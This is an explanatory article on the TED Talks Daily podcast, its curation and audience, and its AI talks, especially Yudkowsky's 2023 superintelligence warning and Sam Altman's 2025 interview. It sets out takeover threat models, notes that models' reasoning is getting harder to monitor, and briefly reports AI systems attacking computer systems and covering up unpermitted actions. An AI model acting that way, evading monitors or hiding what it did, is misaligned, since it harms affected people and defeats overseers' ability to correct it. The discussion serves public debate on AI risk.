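# TED Talks Daily and its talks on artificial intelligence

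## How TED Talks Daily chooses its talks and how many people hear them

TED Talks Daily is a podcast that releases a short talk every day, on almost any subject. The talks come from TED's own conferences (main-stage talks) and from TEDx events, which independent organisers hold locally under licence from TED, an American nonprofit. A typical episode is the audio of a talk that TED also publishes as video, with an introduction by the journalist Elise Hu. Podcasters call the stream of episodes that reaches a listener's app the feed.

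The feed's talks on AI use a few technical terms. In a 2023 talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. In 2025 Chris Anderson, the longtime head of TED, interviewed Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software and the internet, with little supervision.

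### From conference to podcast

TED began in 1984 as a conference on technology, entertainment and design. Anderson, then a magazine publisher, acquired it through a foundation around 2000 and declared that it would work for the public good. He reasoned that the public should therefore be able to see it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *TED's Chris Anderson how to make kindness and giving go viral*. June Cohen, whom Anderson had hired to run TED's media, first tried to get the talks on television, but several networks turned the idea down. In June 2006, TED instead posted its audiences' highest-rated talks on its own site, YouTube and iTunes, according to Wikipedia's article *TED (conference)*. The talks drew a million views within three months.

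The podcast grew out of those online releases, and for years it had no host. Hu, who had covered the Koreas and Japan as a bureau chief for the American broadcaster NPR, became its first host in April 2020, according to *Elise Hu*, a biography from her publisher, Penguin Random House. TED's listing for the show still named her as host in June 2026. In early 2021 TED gathered its podcasts into a network, the TED Audio Collective. An ad-free version of TED Talks Daily for paying members followed in 2022. In November 2024 Acast, a commercial podcast company, took over distribution of the whole network from PRX, a nonprofit public media company.

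### From invitation to episode

TED invites some speakers because a curator already knows their work. Others come through nominations or the Idea Search, a yearly hunt for little-known speakers that Cloe Shasha Brooks oversaw in 2021 (Michigan Public, *Cloe Shasha Brooks*, 2021). Cohen, advising local event organizers on what makes a talk fit for TED's website, put novelty first ("Tell us something new") and compared TED to a magazine that comes out on stage twice a year.

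TED does not usually publicise how it prepares talks after inviting speakers. Much of the process became public in 2023 because TED fell out with the writer and podcaster Coleman Hughes, whom it had invited to speak at that April's conference. Hughes wrote and edited his talk with TED's staff, and TED's fact-checkers reviewed it, according to Hot Air's *How a TED talk on colorblindness was labeled 'racist' and 'dangerous'* (2023), an account from a conservative site that sides with Hughes. The curator Whitney Pennington Rodgers was responsible for the talk throughout. Speakers also rehearse. TED knows exactly what the audience will hear before a talk begins, as the journalist Jesse Singal points out in *Organizational Leaders Like Chris Anderson Should Stop Indulging Their Most Hysterical Employees*.

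After a talk is recorded, TED decides whether and when to publish the video. Five months after the 2023 conference, it had yet to post "quite a few" of the talks, Anderson wrote in a letter printed in The Free Press' *Adam Grant and Chris Anderson Respond to Coleman Hughes* (2023). A separate curation team then selects talks for the podcast, and many published talks never appear on it.

TED's titles tend to state a conclusion rather than name a topic, as in "Why humans should merge with AI" and "Why AI is unlikely to become conscious", which ran within a fortnight of each other in May 2026. Hu reads a short introduction, the recording plays, and the closing credits refer listeners to TED's curation guidelines for how it picks its talks.

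About twenty of the 35 episodes that TED released between 1 May and 4 June 2026 were new talks. Most of these ran between 8 and 21 minutes, and Hu followed a few of them with an interview of the speaker. Another six episodes were re-releases, the oldest of them a mindfulness talk from 2012. Five more, one each Sunday, were episodes of other TED podcasts, most of them labelled "Sunday Pick". At least three were conversations, such as a 52-minute interview with the political scientist Ian Bremmer. The Sunday episodes run for half an hour or more and follow the conventions of an interview show. In one from October 2026, the head of education at OpenAI discussed what AI can do for learning. Episode titles do not show whether a talk comes from the main stage or from a TEDx event, which would be useful to know because different people check the two kinds of talk.

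### The rules, and a test of them

TED has spelled out its rules most fully for TEDx, where it has the least control. TEDx's *Content Guidelines* forbid selling from the stage, political agendas and religious proselytising (including New Age beliefs), and allow only good science. For fact-checking, TED advises the local organiser to ask the speaker for a script annotated with links, open each source and look for the passage that supports the claim. TED estimates that this takes two to twelve hours per talk. Organisers may use AI tools as they would Wikipedia, to find sources that a person then reads. If a speaker cannot support the claims in a talk, the organiser may withhold it, and TED may publish it with an editors' note, remove it from search results or, in extreme cases, take it down.

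The standard is accuracy at the time of publication. This is reasonable, but the feed re-releases old talks, which may no longer be accurate. That risk is greater for talks on AI than for talks on mindfulness.

On politics, TED calls itself nonpartisan, bans no topic outright, and describes itself as "not a place for partisan slams and one-sided arguments". Taken literally, a rule against one-sided arguments would exclude every TED talk, because each is one person making one case for a quarter of an hour with nobody to reply. TED more realistically advises TEDx organisers that a strong talk should address at least some of its own weaknesses. In its statement of principles for the 2027 conference, on its *Meet the speakers* page, TED adds that its content "isn't the final word on anything" and invites sceptics to respond.

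The rule against selling is looser in practice than it sounds. TED warns TEDx organisers about speakers whose solution comes exclusively from their own product or business. But in May 2026 the feed carried talks by Adam Bry, the head of a drone manufacturer, who flew a drone in Tokyo from a laptop on the stage in Vancouver, and by the co-chief executive of Waymo, who argued for driverless cars. TED apparently takes the rule to forbid sales pitches but lets speakers argue that the world needs what they sell. This is a large exception for AI, because many of the people who know the systems best work for the companies that sell them.

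Hughes's talk was a hard test of the rules on accuracy and partisanship. He argued in the 13-minute talk that people should treat one another without regard to race, in private life and in public policy, and that programmes against inequality should be based on class instead. Many in the audience applauded. The next day Anderson told him that Black@TED, a group for black employees, was upset. Hughes agreed to meet the group, but it then declined. At a feedback session on the last day, one speaker called the talk "dangerous and irresponsible", to cheers. About two weeks later Anderson wrote that some staff did not want TED to post it.

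In *Why Is TED Scared of Color Blindness?*, published that September, Hughes accused TED of trying to suppress the talk. A sympathetic blog post, Why Evolution Is True's *TED stiffs Coleman Hughes for conveying a message ideologically unpalatable* (2023), reproduces much of his account. TED first proposed to publish the talk only with a moderated conversation attached. Hughes refused because no other talk carried such a qualification. As a compromise, they agreed that TED would release and promote the talk like any other, and that a debate between Hughes and the New York Times columnist Jamelle Bouie would follow as a separate video at least two weeks later.

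TED published the talk on 28 July, and by 17 August it had 73,000 views on TED's site. The two talks published just before had 569,000 and 787,000 views, and the three published just after had between 460,000 and 489,000. Hughes also found that his was the only talk released around that time that had not gone out on TED Talks Daily, and that TED had put it on YouTube only after he asked.

In his reply in The Free Press, Anderson called the complaint "a reasonably accurate description of what happened" and said that TED had overruled the staff who opposed publication. He denied censorship, since anyone could watch the talk, and said that more than 200,000 people had already seen it or the debate. To explain the low numbers, he said that the neighbouring talks had been on the podcast, "which gives a significant audience boost", and that TED didn't understand YouTube's algorithm either.

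The denial of censorship holds up, but the explanation of the numbers is weaker. Many talks may well never reach the podcast, but by Anderson's own account the talks Hughes had compared his with did, and TED had promised to promote his like any other. The episode page for Hughes's *A case for color blindness* shows that the talk eventually appeared in the feed on 16 November 2023, sixteen weeks after publication and seven weeks after Hughes complained in public. It is unclear whether the podcast team had held it back on purpose or had not got round to it.

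There was also a dispute about evidence, which bears more directly on how far to trust a TED talk on a technical subject. In early May, after the talk and the complaints, TED asked the psychologist Adam Grant for a confidential assessment. Grant, who hosts a TED podcast, judged that a large body of research contradicted Hughes, and relied mainly on a meta-analysis of 167 samples. Hughes read the meta-analysis and found that it linked colour blindness to less stereotyping and less prejudice. Grant acknowledged this in his letter to The Free Press, but replied that colour blindness failed to protect against discrimination and that multiculturalism, which acknowledges group differences, did better overall.

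Hughes replied, in a response quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Coleman Hughes's final word on TED* (2023), that the meta-analysis defined multiculturalism as learning about and valuing cultural differences. He said he favours that too, but opposes policy that discriminates by race. Robert Guttentag, an emeritus professor of psychology, added in a comment there that 73% of the studies were correlational, and that the analysis counted support for diversity policies as one of its four signs of good relations between groups. Someone who opposes race-based policies will score badly on that measure by definition. So "directly contradicted" was too strong, though Grant had a fair point that Hughes should have dealt with the research.

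Under TED's own advice to TEDx organisers, Hughes would have done so before he went on stage. TED's checkers cleared the script without requiring it, and TED looked for the contrary evidence only after people got angry. Not everyone blames TED for what followed. Braver Angels, which stages debates across America's political divide, published a piece by a friend of Hughes's. The friend was frustrated by the conditions but compared them with a compromise his own organisation had made over a debate on voter fraud, which he thought was wise.

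### Who pays

TED Talks Daily is free, and advertising pays for much of it. In July 2023 PRX (2023) announced that it and its sales firm Soundrise would sell the advertising on all of TED's podcasts except TED Radio Hour, which NPR distributes. PRX already distributed the others. Acast then took over advertising sales, hosting and distribution everywhere except Australia and New Zealand. Listeners can pay for a version without adverts, which began as a perk of TED membership on a platform run by Supercast (2022). On Apple's app it now costs $4.99 a month or $49.99 a year.

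TED also uses the feed to promote itself. Episode notes from early May 2026 still invited listeners to a flagship conference "happening this April". The Sunday episodes serve a similar purpose as what podcasters call feed drops, episodes of one show that run in another show's feed. Since 2025 TED has used software from Magellan AI (2025) to see which feed drops and promotions bring in listeners who stay.

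The rest of TED's money comes mainly from its North American conference and from partnerships with companies and foundations. TED says it spends what it earns on free talks and support for TEDx. According to TED's *Programs & initiatives*, the partnerships are meant to connect TED's content and audience to the partners' missions.

In a current example concerning AI, TED and Google opened a worldwide search on 5 October 2026 for five educators to speak at TED2027, the main conference, in San Diego in March. *AI is changing how we teach and learn* (TED, 2026) sets out the terms. Applicants first took a free one-hour online workshop on finding and shaping an idea, then submitted their own by 15 November. Those who finished the workshop also received TED's public speaking course and teaching materials from Google. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy and now TED's vision steward, will lead a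 question-and-answer session to accompany the five talks.

TED did not disclose what Google is paying, if anything, or whether Google has a say in choosing the speakers. More importantly, the search was open only to educators who are "actively using AI" in teaching or course design. A teacher who had tried AI and given it up, or had kept it out of the classroom on principle, could not apply. None of this breaks the rule against selling from the stage, and the five speakers may turn out to be critical of what they use. But Google makes AI tools for schools, and the entry condition ensured that every speaker would be someone who uses such tools.

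### How many people listen

The published audience figures seem to contradict one another. The first comes from Podnews' *TED launches TED Audio Collective for podcasts*, the second from Acast's announcement of its deal with TED, and the third from Hu's biography.

| Source | Figure | What it covers | Date | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podnews | 1.65 million downloads a day | all TED podcasts | early 2021 | 1.65 million |
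| Acast | 176 million listens a year | 26 TED podcasts | 2024 | about 482,000 |
| Penguin Random House | a million downloads a day | TED Talks Daily alone | undated | 1 million |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that one show has twice the audience of the network it belongs to. The figure of a million a day is probably out of date, because it comes from an author's biography, which publishers rarely revise. A million a day would be about 60% of the network's total in early 2021, which is plausible for its biggest show.

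The drop from 1.65 million to 482,000 is harder to interpret because the two figures count different things. A download is one transfer of an episode file to a device, whether or not anyone plays it. Someone who follows a daily show and lets the app fetch every episode generates seven downloads a week, even if they listen only on Mondays. Acast counted "listens", which it did not define in its announcement, but the word suggests a stricter measure than downloads.

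Apple also changed how its podcast app downloads episodes between the two counts. The app used to stop downloading a show when a follower hadn't played it for a while, then download all the missed episodes when the follower came back. Apple ended those catch-up downloads in September 2023. Daily shows stood to lose the most downloads because they have long backlogs, and their counts could fall even if nobody listened less. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of TED's apparent 71% fall is a real loss of audience.

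Chart positions help only a little in estimating the show's audience. According to TED, TED Talks Daily was the second most popular podcast in the world on Spotify in 2020. The latest position on the tracking site Podstatus is 37th in Apple's American chart for Society & Culture, on a page for TED that lists an episode of 28 November 2026. The show has probably slipped, but it is unclear by how much, because the Spotify ranking covers all subjects worldwide and the Apple ranking covers one category in one country.

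If TED Talks Daily kept its 60% share of the network, Acast's total gives a rough estimate of nearly 300,000 listens a day for the podcast in 2024. The figures from the Hughes dispute suggest a similar scale. Talks released on the podcast in the summer of 2023 had between 460,000 and 787,000 views on TED's site within weeks, while the one left off it had 73,000. Anderson's explanation of the gap makes sense only if those counts include podcast plays. Being on the podcast therefore probably adds a few hundred thousand plays to a talk, which may be several times what it would get otherwise.

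## Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 talk on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, and LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. He has worked on alignment since 2001. In the talk, he said that he had more or less founded the field when nobody else found it rewarding enough to work on, and that he thought he had failed.

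Yudkowsky spoke in Vancouver on Tuesday 18 April 2023, at the same conference as Coleman Hughes. TED had invited him only the Friday before. Anderson told the audience about the late invitation and said it was meant to add a more urgent voice, according to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*. That left four days for the editing, checking and rehearsal that a main-stage talk normally gets. Yudkowsky had six minutes and no slides.

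A TEDx account posted the recording too early, and it soon disappeared. TED Talks Daily released the talk on 11 July 2023, twelve weeks after the conference, under the title *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* The video on TED's site runs 10 minutes 32 seconds, and almost half of it is an interview by Anderson, whose questions begin at 5:42. One important step of the argument comes up only in the interview.

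### The argument

Yudkowsky's case has four stated premises:

1. Nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do. Developers nudge enormous tables of numbers towards better performance until the system works, and cannot explain why it does.
2. Nobody can calculate when such a system will surpass people. Yudkowsky's "wild guess" was that it would take between zero and two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals.
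3. There is no agreed plan for surviving this. Scientists have no consensus on how things will go well, and no engineering plan exists that is detailed enough to criticise.
4. The first serious failure would be the last. Science normally learns from its mistakes, but here nobody would be left alive to try again.

He drew two conclusions from these, one much stronger than the other. The weaker is that people should be very worried. He told the audience that they didn't have to believe his predictions of exact disasters to be worried, only to expect that an unprecedented engineering problem would not go right on the first critical try. The lack of a plan and a second chance is enough to support that.

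The stronger conclusion is that if people build a superintelligence in anything like present conditions, "we are all going to die". This also requires that the system would want something incompatible with human survival and that it would win. Yudkowsky asserted both. He supported the second claim with an analogy to chess. For the first, he said that rewarding an AI for answers people like does not produce a mind that still wants nice things once it is smarter than its trainers. He had no time to explain why and referred the audience to his essay "List of Lethalities".

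Neither conclusion depends on the premise about timing, since superintelligence would be just as dangerous to build if it were a century away. The premise about understanding matters indirectly. If engineers could read a system's goals, they could check them before releasing it, and the first try would be less risky. But they might find that the goals were bad and not know how to fix them.

The premise about the missing plan is true, but a lack of consensus that things will go well doesn't imply a consensus that they will go badly. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the largest so far. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Critics thought the survey's framing was biased towards alarm. Even if the results are taken at face value, a 10% chance is more than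 enough to support Yudkowsky's weaker conclusion but far too low to support the stronger one.

### Chess and the air conditioner

People often ask Yudkowsky how an AI would kill everyone. In the talk, he answered with an analogy to Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. He can predict that Stockfish would beat a human opponent, but he can't predict its moves, because if he could, he would play as well as it does.

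The chess analogy is a good answer to the weak objection that Yudkowsky cannot say how a superintelligence would win, since someone may still be able to predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. But the analogy assumes most of what is in dispute. In chess, the two sides have opposite goals by definition, they start with equal forces, and nothing outside the board counts. A strong player with a big enough head start in pieces can beat Stockfish, and humanity would start with the power stations, factories and armies. People can also be confident about Stockfish because they have watched it play, and there is no similar record for a superintelligence.

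Anderson first asked how an AI might manage the necessary steps of escaping onto the internet and taking command of physical resources. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine sending the design of an air conditioner back to the 11th century. Craftsmen might manage to build it but would still be surprised when cold air came out, because they didn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. A smarter opponent can use laws of nature unknown to the other side, so inspecting its plans may give no protection. Yudkowsky thought the human brain was a likely source of such surprises, since nobody fully understands how it works, and an AI might become extremely persuasive. He also mentioned synthetic biology and machines built from stronger materials than proteins.

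The air conditioner example shows that a weaker party can have a complete blueprint and still not understand what it does, but it doesn't show that discoveries of that size are still waiting or that an AI could make them quickly. Getting from 11th-century knowledge to the air conditioner took a great many experiments, and thinking faster does not remove the need to run them. Yudkowsky and his critics differ a great deal on how much a superintelligence could work out without slow physical trial and error, and the talk hardly addresses the question.

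Anderson then asked why an AI would want to harm anyone, given that it has no envy or anger. Yudkowsky answered that it wouldn't need either. If a system has at least one goal that never saturates, it will always prefer more of something, and getting more of almost anything takes matter and energy. The system could then kill people as a side effect of using up the Earth's resources, or to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Alignment researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the tendency of very different final goals to lead to the same intermediate ones. The reasoning is sound for unlimited goals, but it is less clear that training would produce them. Yudkowsky did not argue on stage that it would, beyond saying that a single unlimited component would be enough.

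### The ban he asked for

Yudkowsky said he had no realistic plan. His "best bad take" was an international coalition to ban large training runs, the months of computation that produce a new model. To enforce the ban everywhere, governments would track every sale of GPUs, the chips used for training, and monitor every data centre. They would also have to be willing to risk a shooting war to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that had not joined. He did not expect any of this to happen.

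He had gone further a few weeks earlier in the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, where he wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. Some people in AI therefore saw him as potentially destructive, and Anderson asked whether he would draw the line anywhere.

Yudkowsky replied that the job needs states and international agreements, and that force ultimately tends to back all such agreements. He had not proposed that individuals use violence, and said the "killer argument" against it was that it would not work. This argument is practical, and many listeners would have preferred a moral one, but it might persuade someone who already believes the world is at stake and would dismiss a moral rule.

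Yudkowsky's claim about treaties is too broad. Trade and climate agreements mostly rely on each side wanting the other to keep cooperating. But one country could defeat a ban on AI training by cheating, and would gain a great deal if the cheating succeeded, so arms control is the closer comparison.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, made a much milder proposal in the same session. He called for a neutral global body, supported by governments and big business, to govern AI.

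### In the hall and afterwards

The session also included OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who demonstrated new ChatGPT features, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, who urged the United States and its allies to adopt military AI faster than their adversaries. Most of the audience raised their hands when asked if AI excited them, and most did so again when asked if it scared them, according to Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023). People laughed at several points during Yudkowsky's talk, some of them nervously, and many stood to applaud at the end.

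Leberecht (2023), in *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, recalls the "astonished faces" of an audience of 1,800, many of them staunch technological optimists. At a private dinner on AI the next day, the host asked the roughly 150 guests who was only concerned about the technology, and one person raised a hand. When he asked who was only excited, half the room did. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have persuaded many of them, though some may have missed the talk and a show of hands is a poor survey. Leberecht himself found the AI developers on stage less trustworthy than Yudkowsky, partly because the developers had something to sell.

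People who already shared Yudkowsky's worry disagreed about his performance. Some thought he had skipped too many steps for newcomers and that his manner would harden opposition. Others thought his lack of polish helped, since he was plainly not seeking status.

TED's title and description were milder than the talk. Yudkowsky had said that everyone would die, but TED titled the talk "Will superintelligent AI end the world?" and wrote in the description that superintelligent AI "could probably kill us all". The question mark is defensible, because the claim is contested and TED does not endorse it. But TED was less careful with a talk from the same session by the computer scientist Yejin Choi, which it titled "Why AI is incredibly smart and shockingly stupid", a claim that many researchers would also have contested.

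A year later, Marcus (2024) reviewed the 2023 speakers in *TED, AI, and the test of time*. He joked that he was happy to report that AI had not killed everyone so far, and judged that the "realists", Choi and himself, had done better than either the optimists or the pessimist. The joke is fair, but a year of survival is very weak evidence against a prediction that had no date and concerned a machine nobody had built. Marcus also made the more substantial claim that AI was no closer to having the means or the motivation to annihilate humanity than it had been a year before. That claim looks weaker after the 2026 incidents described below.

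Yudkowsky and Marcus met again in a podcast discussion hosted by Hughes. The third guest, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, wrote afterwards that two of the guests would sometimes side against Yudkowsky and sometimes against Marcus (Aaronson, in *Will AI Destroy Us?*). All three guests accepted that AI could go catastrophically wrong for humanity.

### The book and its critics

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published a book-length version of the talk's argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it they explain why they think training would not produce an AI that wants what its makers want, which the talk had no time to cover. Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and had children, but it produced humans who like sweet tastes and sex, and who now invent artificial sweeteners and contraception.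 They argue that training an AI to behave well likewise gives it drives that match good behaviour only under the conditions of training. They also propose a threshold for the ban, under which nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring.

The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the analogy because developers, unlike evolution, can test a model in a wide range of situations, look for bad behaviour and change the training. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, questioned the claim that people get only one critical try. She thought the claim made sense if AI jumps suddenly from harmless to unstoppable, but that the book did too little to show that such a jump would happen. If capabilities rise gradually, she argued, people get many tries at controlling systems that are dangerous but still beatable. Collier's objection is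 more serious for the TED talk, because even the talk's weaker conclusion relies on there being no second chance.

Recent experience gives some support to both sides. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) comes from the team at the AI company Anthropic that studies what happens inside models. Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and the team investigates such cases to find the causes. So developers do make mistakes, survive them and learn something, as Collier's argument would suggest.

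But developers have mostly caught such problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, and Lindsey worries that this will work less well as models improve, because they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the talk, Yudkowsky warned about clever ideas that work on earlier systems and break when the AI gets smarter. Reading what models write still works, but it is becoming less reliable, in line with his warning.

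### Can anyone understand these systems now?

For years Anthropic's team tried to explain models completely by splitting them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

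Cammarata takes a more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The field had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to do several unrelated jobs. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Most researchers concluded that networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of room. Cammarata once believed this too, but now blames ordinary design flaws and weak tools. Almost no neurons made sense in the last layer of an early image model, but at least 99% did after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

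Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is correct, "nobody understands" will be false of the system's parts. But a person could know what every neuron responds to and still be unable to predict what the whole system will do in a new situation.

Yudkowsky's argument depends only on the narrower claim that nobody can look inside a model and confirm that it is safe. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Henry quotes, largely agrees with this claim. Nanda is optimistic about using these methods to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that a failure to do so "tells us little". He also doubts that any current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, though he considers the work worthwhile for the systems that come before it.

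### A rival view

Other critics think Yudkowsky starts from the wrong picture of how technology changes the world. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without being anything like a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, develop this into a research programme. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials still take years.

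They use the term "technological determinism" for the belief that superintelligence will easily overcome such bottlenecks. The three note with some surprise that many heads of AI companies share this belief with some of the industry's fiercest critics. Yudkowsky's talk fits the description. He agrees with the companies about how powerful the technology will be, but not about whether anyone will survive it.

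The bottleneck argument is stronger against the companies' promises than against Yudkowsky's fears, because a hostile AI would not seek permission for steps such as clinical trials. It would still have to do experiments, obtain materials and get things built, and those delays might give people time to notice. Kapoor and colleagues also have some evidence that AI cannot yet do open-ended research by itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

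The two sides also want governments to do different things. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they put less faith in restricting them. They favour many layers of defence, including alignment, and think the most neglected layer is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Such resilience would help against an AI that does serious damage and can still be stopped, but it would probably achieve very little against the opponent Yudkowsky described, which wins the way Stockfish wins at chess.

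## Chris Anderson's 2025 interview with Sam Altman

Anderson interviewed Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, on stage on 11 April 2025, the last day of that year's main TED conference in Vancouver. TED Talks Daily released the recording four days later as *OpenAI's Sam Altman talks ChatGPT, AI agents and superintelligence* (2025). The interview lasted 47 minutes, compared with the six minutes Yudkowsky had in 2023 to argue that governments should ban the training of more powerful AI, a ban that would stop companies including OpenAI.

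TED also released the recording as *OpenAI's Sam Altman Talks the Future of AI, Safety and Power*, which describes it better than the podcast title. Safety and power took up more than half of the conversation, while superintelligence came up only twice, in passing. Anderson spent a lot of time on whether people should trust Altman, which the podcast title doesn't suggest.

### Artists and consent

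Anderson began with things he had made using OpenAI's tools: a video of Altman revealing secrets at TED, a diagram of the difference between intelligence and consciousness, and a piece in which Charlie Brown thinks of himself as an AI. Anderson found the last one "rather profound". But according to the transcript from Singju Post, Altman said there was no way to know whether the model was thinking that or had seen it many times in its training data, and asked how much anyone would care if they couldn't tell the difference.

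When Anderson asked what a management consultant should make of all this, Altman said employers would expect more of people, but the tools would make it easy to keep up. He did not address the possibility that the consultant's clients could use the same tools instead of hiring consultants.

Anderson then said the Charlie Brown piece looked like theft, since OpenAI had no deal with the Peanuts estate. The audience applauded, and Altman told them they could clap all they wanted. He said creative work probably needed a new economic model, but he wasn't sure what it would look like.

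Anderson then raised the harder case of the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, who had shown the conference a talk that ChatGPT wrote in her style and had said that she did not consent to it. Altman answered that OpenAI's image tool does not imitate living artists by name, though it will imitate a studio or a movement. This missed the point, because Cadwalladr was complaining about text, and ChatGPT had imitated her writing.

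Anderson suggested that anyone named in a prompt should get a share of the revenue. Altman objected that a musician could never say how much of a new song came from each song they had heard as a child. Anderson replied that he meant only people named by the user. Altman then agreed that a scheme in which artists opt in and get paid would be "a good thing to explore".

Anderson needed three attempts to get that far, and Altman still had not made a commitment. VentureBeat (2025) nevertheless reported that OpenAI was working on a system to compensate artists. The two men did not discuss the larger question of whether OpenAI should have asked, or paid, the people whose work it used for training.

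### Open models and user numbers

Anderson next asked how much DeepSeek had shaken Altman. The Chinese company's model had reportedly cost far less to build than OpenAI's, and it was open, meaning that anyone could download and run it. Altman said OpenAI had been late to act on open models and would now release one better than any existing one. He accepted that some people would use it in ways he didn't like.

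Anderson also asked whether spending tens of billions of dollars could still buy a lasting lead. Altman replied that he was begging people for more chips and that DeepSeek hadn't affected ChatGPT's growth. That is evidence of demand, but a company can have more customers than it can serve and still lose its lead later. Altman was more forthcoming a few minutes later, saying that very smart models would become commodities to some degree and that OpenAI would try to build the best product around them.

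Altman said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI last gave a figure. Anderson added that Altman had told him backstage that something, apparently the use of computing power, had doubled in a few weeks. Altman pointed out that he had said this privately. Anderson apologised and offered to edit it out, but the exchange is still in the recording. VentureBeat reported 800 million weekly users, a number that Altman did not give in the interview. It may have come from his statement that about 10% of the world used OpenAI's systems a lot.

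OpenAI had just extended ChatGPT's memory to cover a user's past conversations. Anderson had asked it what it knew about him, and the answer left him excited and "a little bit queasy". Altman said it might eventually listen to people throughout the day, if they wanted, and become an extension of them. Anderson did not ask who else would have access to what it heard.

### Safety, AGI and agents

Anderson asked Altman about the scariest thing he had seen inside OpenAI. Altman spoke of "moments of awe" and said the company was not hiding a conscious or self-improving model. He thought the big risks were bioterrorism, cyberattacks, and models that improve themselves until people lose control. When Anderson asked how many people had left the safety team and why, Altman said he didn't know the exact number and that there were different views about AI safety, and he pointed to OpenAI's track record.

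Anderson did not accept the track record as an answer. If the technology's power is growing exponentially, he said, the important thing is whether the company can shut things down quickly when it sees a danger. Altman agreed, and added that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low".

This is the main disagreement between Altman and Yudkowsky. Like Collier's objection to Yudkowsky, Altman's method relies on dangerous abilities arriving gradually, and it also needs somebody to notice the early failures. The method fits badly with his plan for a powerful open model, because OpenAI cannot take back a model that people have downloaded.

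Anderson then asked why ChatGPT did not already count as AGI. Altman said that it couldn't keep learning, discover new science, or do every job that a person does at a computer. He might accept the last ability alone as a definition of AGI. But when Anderson asked whether OpenAI had a clear definition, and when it might reach AGI, Altman joked that 10 of its researchers would give 14 definitions.

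Anderson found this worrying in a company whose mission was to reach AGI safely. Altman replied that models would keep improving well past anything people call AGI, so they had to be safe at every stage. He has a point, since nothing special has to happen on the day a system meets a definition. But with a definition, a company can commit in advance to doing something at a certain stage, and outsiders can more easily tell when that stage has come. Altman also never said when he expected AGI.

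The discussion of agents was the most important part of the interview. Anderson had tried to book a restaurant with Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, but stopped when it required his credit card. He said that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had warned the same conference about agents, and asked how OpenAI could release agents without letting them go too far.

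Altman recalled that people were once afraid to type their card numbers into websites, but became comfortable after companies built anti-fraud systems. He called agents the most "consequential safety challenge we have yet faced", because their mistakes do more damage. But he thought OpenAI had a strong reason to get them right, because "a good product is a safe product" and people would not use an agent that might empty their bank account or delete their data.

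Anderson raised a different danger, in which one person gives an agent a malicious task and the agent copies itself everywhere to carry it out, and asked whether OpenAI had drawn any red lines. Altman referred to the company's preparedness framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and how it would reduce them before a release. He did not name any red lines. Instead he remarked that Anderson was evidently not a big fan of AI, and Anderson protested that he used it every day.

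Altman had told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Anderson asked if he still believed that. Altman said he had "learned more about how the government works" and no longer thought it quite the right proposal. He still wanted external safety testing, perhaps under a framework the companies would create themselves. He didn't say what he had learned about government, or whether an outside tester could stop a release.

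### The question of authority

Anderson had asked one of OpenAI's models for the most penetrating question he could put to Altman. After two minutes, it generated a question about who had given Altman, or anyone, the moral authority to reshape the destiny of the species, and how he was personally accountable if he was wrong. Altman said that Anderson had been asking versions of this for half an hour and asked what Anderson thought, and the audience applauded.

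Anderson told Altman that he was in awe of what Altman had built but that some people no longer trusted him, and asked about his core values. Altman called himself "a nuanced character" and then talked about OpenAI. He said its goal was to build AGI and make it safe and widely available, and he thought it would be hard to give the company a bad grade.

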